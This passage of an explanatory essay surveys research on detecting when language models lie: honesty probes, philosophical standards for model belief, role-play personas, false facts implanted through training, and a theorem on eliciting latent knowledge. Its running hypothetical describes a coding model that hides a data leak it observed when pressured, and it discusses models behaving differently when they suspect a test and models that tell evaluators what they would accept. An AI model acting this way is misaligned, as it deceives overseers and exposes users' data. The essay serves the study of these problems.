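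Other probes have failed because they learned something that usually accompanies honesty. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models, which replied both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. At first, the true and false answers came with different instructions, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the character. The researchers then put both answers after the character's instructions. In a separate test, the wrong answer to a sum followed the required format and the right answer broke it. For "What is 7 + 6?", with the answer required in square brackets, the options were "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

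| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instructions | Right answer breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Pairs of true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, including cases where the instructions demand a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

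A score of 0.032 means that the probe rated the wrong answer as more truthful in about 97% of comparisons, apparently because it had learned to recognize obedience. The last row shows a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained to avoid this mistake, so its perfect score on the format test is unsurprising. Its result on the characters is more impressive. There may be other misleading cues, because one earlier probe passed all three of the researchers' tests for such cues on Gemma 4 but scored only 0.171 on the characters with the same instructions.

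### When the comparison breaks down

Suppose the coding model always denies flaws in its own programs, so that all twelve neutral answers and the pressured ones are close to 0.05. An honest model that had overlooked the flaw would produce the same numbers, so the two-step test can't distinguish the two. The engineer could use a probe, but she would be assuming that lies about this flaw resemble the lies the probe was trained on. She could also look for a context in which the model is honest, for example by presenting the program as another developer's work. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour more leniently when told that another copy of Claude was responsible, but by only 0.1 points out of 10. The false answers could also be triggered by a small detail, such as her name or the time of day. If that detail appears in all twelve prompts, she will learn no more from twelve wordings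 than from one.

A model that notices it is being tested can bias the comparison in either direction. It may tell the truth under pressure because it expects someone to grade the answer, or write falsehoods freely because it assumes that nobody real will read them. Ren and colleagues therefore avoided placeholder names such as "ABC Company" and "John Doe". Anthropic measures how often its models say they suspect a test, and found that Mythos 5.1 did so about as often as earlier models. This count misses suspicions that the model doesn't write down, and Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. The engineer can get better evidence by asking her questions during real work and again in an obviously artificial setting. If the model lies in 20% of the realistic cases and 3% of the artificial ones, a benchmark of artificial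 cases will badly underestimate how often it lies in real work.

Pressure can also change what a model believes. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claimed new evidence, but real situations often combine evidence with an incentive. Suppose the engineer's manager tells the model both that an outside audit found nothing and that the project depends on a clean report. The engineer can separate the two effects by also testing a prompt that mentions only the audit. If the model answers 0.92 to a neutral prompt, 0.60 with the audit alone and 0.05 with both, the first drop of 0.32 may be a sincere response to evidence, while the further drop of 0.55 appears only when the incentive is added.

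Even that part could be sincere if the incentive leads the model to reason selectively until it is convinced. Asking again in a fresh context won't settle this, because it removes the reasoning that changed the model's mind. A probe can take a reading during the denial. But the probe from von Klinski and colleagues is meant to compare a statement with the model's default belief, so if it works as intended, it will flag a sincere change of mind as a lie. To tell the two apart, the engineer would need a probe tested on models whose beliefs really did change during a conversation.

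## When does a model's output count as a report of a belief?

Lying requires beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have any. Some look for beliefs in a model's activations, while others ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps us predict what it does. Sceptics think the word "belief" is misleading in either case.

### Four requirements for a belief

Bets and payments reveal little about what a model believes, but researchers can read and alter every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look for an internal marker of truth, a pattern of activations that tags claims as true or false and influences what the model writes. They set four requirements, which a pattern can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

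- Accuracy: the pattern mostly marks claims correctly on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: its readings roughly obey logic and probability, and rewording a claim without changing its meaning doesn't change them.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the pattern works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the pattern when it decides what to write.

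No single requirement is enough to establish that a model's output reports a belief. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy on common facts, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is also not enough, since a marker for what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as a marker for truth.

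Suppose an engineer wants to know whether her coding model believes that outsiders can read customer data through a program it wrote. She can't check a probe's accuracy on that claim because she doesn't know whether it is true, so she first has to test the probe on claims she already knows to be true or false.

| Requirement | What she tests | Evidence for a belief | What could mislead her |
|---|---|---|---|
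| Accuracy | Programs in which she has planted or repaired such a leak | The probe marks the claim true only for the leaking programs | The probe may have learned to recognize untidy code |
| Coherence | "Outsiders can read the data", "outsiders cannot read the data" and "the data are safe from outsiders" | Readings of about 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 | A marker for "a reviewer would object" could give the same readings |
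| Uniformity | A probe trained only on geography and arithmetic | It also separates leaking programs from repaired ones | The model may mark truth differently in code |
| Use | The model's work on the program after she pushes the marker towards "false" | The model stops adding an access check that it would otherwise add | The change may have damaged its coding in general |

If the probe passes these tests and then reads 0.9 for the disputed program while the model reports a 5% chance of a leak, she has good grounds to say the model believes there is a leak. Use is the hardest requirement to test, because a model's behaviour also depends on its aims. Accurate beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, but the two will write different things.

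Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity. The direction marking truth in a model's activations could differ even between positive and negated sentences about cities, so a model might represent truth in several ways rather than one. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may fail their requirements, and they think it would then be much less useful to say that models have beliefs. But people attributed beliefs to one another long before anyone could look inside a brain, and many theories of belief don't require an internal marker.

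### Belief as an explanation of behaviour

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's interpretationist view, which holds that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. For example, a programmer who realizes that a model mistakenly "thinks" her project uses a particular software tool knows what to add to the prompt. On this view, she is justified in attributing the belief to the model because doing so is useful in this way.

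But to infer a belief from an action, we need to know what the agent wants. We can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, but a model's goals are much less clear. If the coding model reports no leak, it may believe there is none and want to inform the engineer, or believe there is one and want to please her. An ordinary conversation also provides no action to compare with the model's words. Smith and colleagues suggest that coding agents may be easier to interpret because they act as well as talk. If the model says the program is safe but refuses to load real customer records into it, its action is evidence against its report.

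Outputs are also hard to interpret because a prompt can change the belief being measured. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. When questioned, it usually kept saying it was Qwen, and stopped only when given convincing evidence or prompts like those used to make models break their rules. When they instead had it play characters from the MASK honesty test and then told it to stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini.

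Smith and colleagues think the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, while the MASK prompts only led to role-play. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which suggests that Gemini wasn't simply obeying its instructions when it responded to the Qwen prompt. An evaluator who asks the same question in two contexts therefore can't assume that the model holds the same belief in both.

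### The case for scepticism

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a chatbot plays characters "all the way down", with no true voice behind them. They give the example of a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. The chatbot never settled on an object, and in their view it never settles on a single character either. On this account, a model that says there is no leak is writing what a helpful assistant would plausibly say at that point, so its statement is neither a sincere mistake nor a lie.

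Herrmann and Levinstein reply that we can't infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people came to track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. A model trained to predict text about software may likewise have learned to represent which programs work. The game, moreover, shows only that the chatbot had no secret object in mind. The chatbot could still represent the fact that bicycles have wheels, whichever object it eventually names.

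*AI and World Models* (2026) goes further and states that there are no beliefs inside a language model. It says people think otherwise because of an instinct to see a mind in anything that can hold a conversation. That instinct would explain why people attribute beliefs to models even if models had none, but it isn't evidence that they have none.

Murray Shanahan's position is milder than his critics have assumed. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that his concern is when the word "belief" is appropriate. He argues that it applies most naturally to creatures that can go and find out whether something is true. A person asked whether a pot is full can look inside and change her answer, but a simple chatbot can't. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) treats this ability to check one's words against reality as central to belief in the fullest sense.

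Shanahan thinks the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as systems gain image input, tools and bodies. By this standard, a coding agent that runs its program, sees customer data leak out and corrects its report is a much better candidate for having beliefs than the chatbots of 2023. The role-play paper also focused on models before post-training, so its argument applies less directly to a post-trained assistant.

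In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) say they think that researchers who call a model 75% confident generally mean it literally. They also think models may plausibly have degrees of confidence, but they call the evidence inconclusive and argue that the usual readouts might not measure this confidence even if it exists. A stated figure is sampled at random, and nobody has explained why how often a model gives an answer across repeated samples should match its confidence in that answer, even with neutral sampling settings.

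Token probabilities describe words rather than claims, so hedged replies are also a problem. The usual calculation counts only "yes" and "no" and ignores replies such as "probably". If "yes" has a probability of 0.70, "no" 0.10 and "probably" 0.12, leaving out "probably" gives 0.70/0.80, or 88%. Counting it as a 60% chance gives (0.70 + 0.12 × 0.6)/0.92, or 84%. The choice makes little difference here, though Keeling and Street are right that no obvious rule settles what probability to assign to "probably". It would matter much more if most of the replies were hedged.

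The best reply is that a noisy instrument can still measure something. Keeling and Street say that the case for models having confidence would be stronger if confidence best explained what models can do. Smolin and Wilder later found roughly this kind of evidence when they showed that one hidden number predicts many of a model's judgments and decisions, although that number might represent something other than confidence.

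### When a model plays Darwin

If a model only ever plays characters, we might expect its internal marker of truth to change with the character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical personas, ten real people such as Darwin and five general types. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have accepted, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light, and 120 false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Since both sets are false, a difference in the marker between them should reflect the character's views.

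They gave Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B these personas in four ways:

- a prompt describing the character
- a series of biographical questions and answers in the prompt
- training on 300 answers written in character
- "character training", which teaches the model a written account of the character's outlook and then trains it on descriptions of itself in character

For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly much more widely.

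The researchers used a probe scaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also presented each statement as the model's own claim, told the model that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it defended the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama.

| Training | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
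|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't fully comparable because it concerns different statements. Its probe result comes from claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

Prompts alone also changed the probe's readings very little, even though the prompted models took on the character's identity in every test. After training on answers in character, Llama defended 64.9% of the true claims the character would have accepted but only 14.2% of the false ones. It often withdrew a historical error while still speaking as the character, so it seems to have been playing a role while still representing the modern facts. Character training had a deeper effect, making Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the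 original model did.

The probe may not measure belief alone. The historical errors scored 0.43 after training on in-character answers, so they must have scored about 0.38 before. Llama may have been unsure about some of these claims, or the probe may partly respond to how plausible a statement sounds. Its readings also only weakly predicted which claims a model would defend (average correlation 0.21).

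These results support von Klinski and colleagues' decision to compare a prompted character's claims with the assistant's default belief, because a prompt seems to leave that belief mostly unchanged. The comparison is less reliable after character training, which may have changed the belief itself.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Researchers can also give a model a false belief and see how far it spreads. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as invented news, and others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. They used a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the network, and training on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

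Slocum and colleagues measured the depth of a model's belief in a fact by checking whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for real knowledge. For the false fact that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, one related task was to write software for an oven.

Direct edits mostly failed. Prompted models used the false facts in related tasks but often abandoned them under challenge. Models trained on documents usually kept them, even after being told that their training had included something false or after four rounds of argument with another model. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made little difference.

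Models relied on absurd facts less consistently. The model trained on a false cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked what was wrong with a text containing it. There is no good yes-or-no answer to whether this model believed the law. It is more informative to say where the model relied on the law and where it rejected it.

A probe trained to detect implanted falsehoods identified most of them. Among those implanted by training on documents, it missed the most plausible ones, including all the invented events from after the model's training data ended. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a falsehood, because the invented documents also differed from ordinary text in their wording.

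Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary truth probes marked most of the implanted facts as true after either document training or prompting. This seems to conflict with the results of Sturgeon and colleagues, whose prompts barely changed the probe's output. The content of the prompts is a more likely explanation than where the statements appeared in the conversation, since Sturgeon and colleagues got nearly the same results when they used Slocum and colleagues' placement. Slocum and colleagues chose the most convincing of 20 prompts for each fact, while Sturgeon and colleagues asked the model to be someone else. A model may treat a convincing prompt as information and a prompt to be someone else as a request to perform.

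Researchers could also use implanted facts to test methods of lie detection, by giving the model a reason to deny an implanted fact and checking whether the method detects the lie. As Smith and colleagues point out, researchers would first have to show that the model really believed the fact, using much the same tests as for any other belief. Still, knowing what went into the training gives them a reason, independent of the model's answers, to expect the belief.

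### Whose belief is it?

When the engineer asks a model for a probability, the answer might express a belief of the network, of the assistant persona, or of a character in the prompt. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the underlying system has beliefs of its own, though a character it plays can appear to have them.

Marks and colleagues give the assistant a more special status in their persona selection model, which *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes. On this account, a network learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) counts a character as a persona only if it has a stable profile, with broadly coherent beliefs and values, so a role the model plays for a few sentences may not qualify.

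Researchers can study these personas inside the network. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) mapped 275 roles in the activations of three open models and examined where the default assistant lies among them. *Story Imprinting* found that the assistant could acquire traits from human characters when the model was trained on stories about them.

Whether we attribute beliefs to the assistant or to the network matters when the evidence conflicts. Suppose a probe suggests that the network represents the leak, but the assistant gives the leak a 5% chance even when it has no reason to mislead. If beliefs belong to the assistant, it might be sincere but lack access to the network's information. The engineer can test this by altering the representation that the probe found. If the assistant then stops adding access checks or starts using real customer records, the representation was guiding its work, and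 it is hard to call the assistant ignorant of the leak. If nothing changes, the network may contain the information without the assistant using it.

### Why rewarding true answers may not produce honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask whether training can make a model report its beliefs about things that its developers can't check. In their definitions, an answer y to a question about a quantity Y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if y is the model's best guess, so that for every alternative z

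P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = z | o)

where P is the model's own probability and o is what it has observed.

This definition suits plain assertions but is too loose for probabilities. If a model believes there is a 40% chance of a leak, its best guess is "no leak", so that answer is honest even if a leak exists. If it reports a 5% chance, its best guess is still "no leak", but it has understated its belief by 35 percentage points. Probability reports need a stricter standard, under which the stated probability should match the believed one. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of question would need other definitions.

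Their argument assumes that the model has well-defined beliefs, makes no mistakes about what it directly observes, and divides the world into the same variables as its developers do. It also assumes that feedback can depend only on what the evaluator can observe, and that the training procedure does not favor one model over another when both perform equally well in training.

Suppose the engineer trains a model on 1,000 programs in which she can find every leak. An honest model reports its own best guess. Another model, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, reports what she would conclude. Both get all 1,000 right and earn the same reward, so training may produce either one. On a later program with a leak too subtle for her to find, the honest model reports the leak and the simulator says the program is safe. If she makes predictable mistakes during training, honest answers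 will sometimes earn less reward, and a fully capable model will learn to simulate her.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't show that honest models are impossible or even unlikely. If reporting a belief is easier to learn than predicting the engineer's judgment, training might favour honesty anyway. The theorem doesn't cover training that uses a model's internal activations as feedback, and it doesn't rule out measuring a model's beliefs after training. But a readout tested only on questions the evaluator can answer might likewise measure what she would accept rather than what the model believes.

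### How far the comparison with people holds

We can't observe people's beliefs either, but we still learn a great deal by asking about them. The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis argued that to interpret someone, we have to begin with some charity about their beliefs. For Davidson, this meant assuming that the person is right about most things. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement is based on the same idea.

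People can also lack a precise belief until someone asks. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at work without a keycard and says it is at home. There may be no fact about whether this person believed it was on the bed or in a coat pocket. People often form a judgment while answering, as the evidence on wording showed, so a model's doing the same is not a good reason to deny that it has beliefs.

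But people usually remember the judgments they form. A person playing twenty questions can think of a bicycle and stick to it. Someone who forms an opinion about a new tax during a survey may repeat it to a friend the next day and vote accordingly. A model's new judgment may disappear when the conversation ends, and another copy of the model may reach a different judgment.

Asking a model the same question a thousand times can reveal differences between its answers that a single interview with a person would hide. But if 920 copies answer that a program leaks and 80 answer that it doesn't, that doesn't make any one copy 92% sure, because each may have been certain of its own answer.

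Resetting a model can also erase the belief the evaluator wants to test. Suppose the coding model runs a security scan, sees customer data leak, and tells the engineer that the program is safe. A human programmer who had seen the scan would still know about the leak the next morning, but a fresh copy of the model would not. It might sincerely estimate a 5% chance of a leak, and its answer would make the original look honest.

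The engineer can copy her conversation with the model just after the scan, then ask about the leak neutrally in one copy and threaten to cancel the project before asking in the other. An interviewer can't return a human witness to the same moment to ask again. If the neutral copy reports the leak and the threatened copy denies it, the model was able to draw the right conclusion from the scan, but the engineer would still have to infer that the threatened copy had drawn it too.
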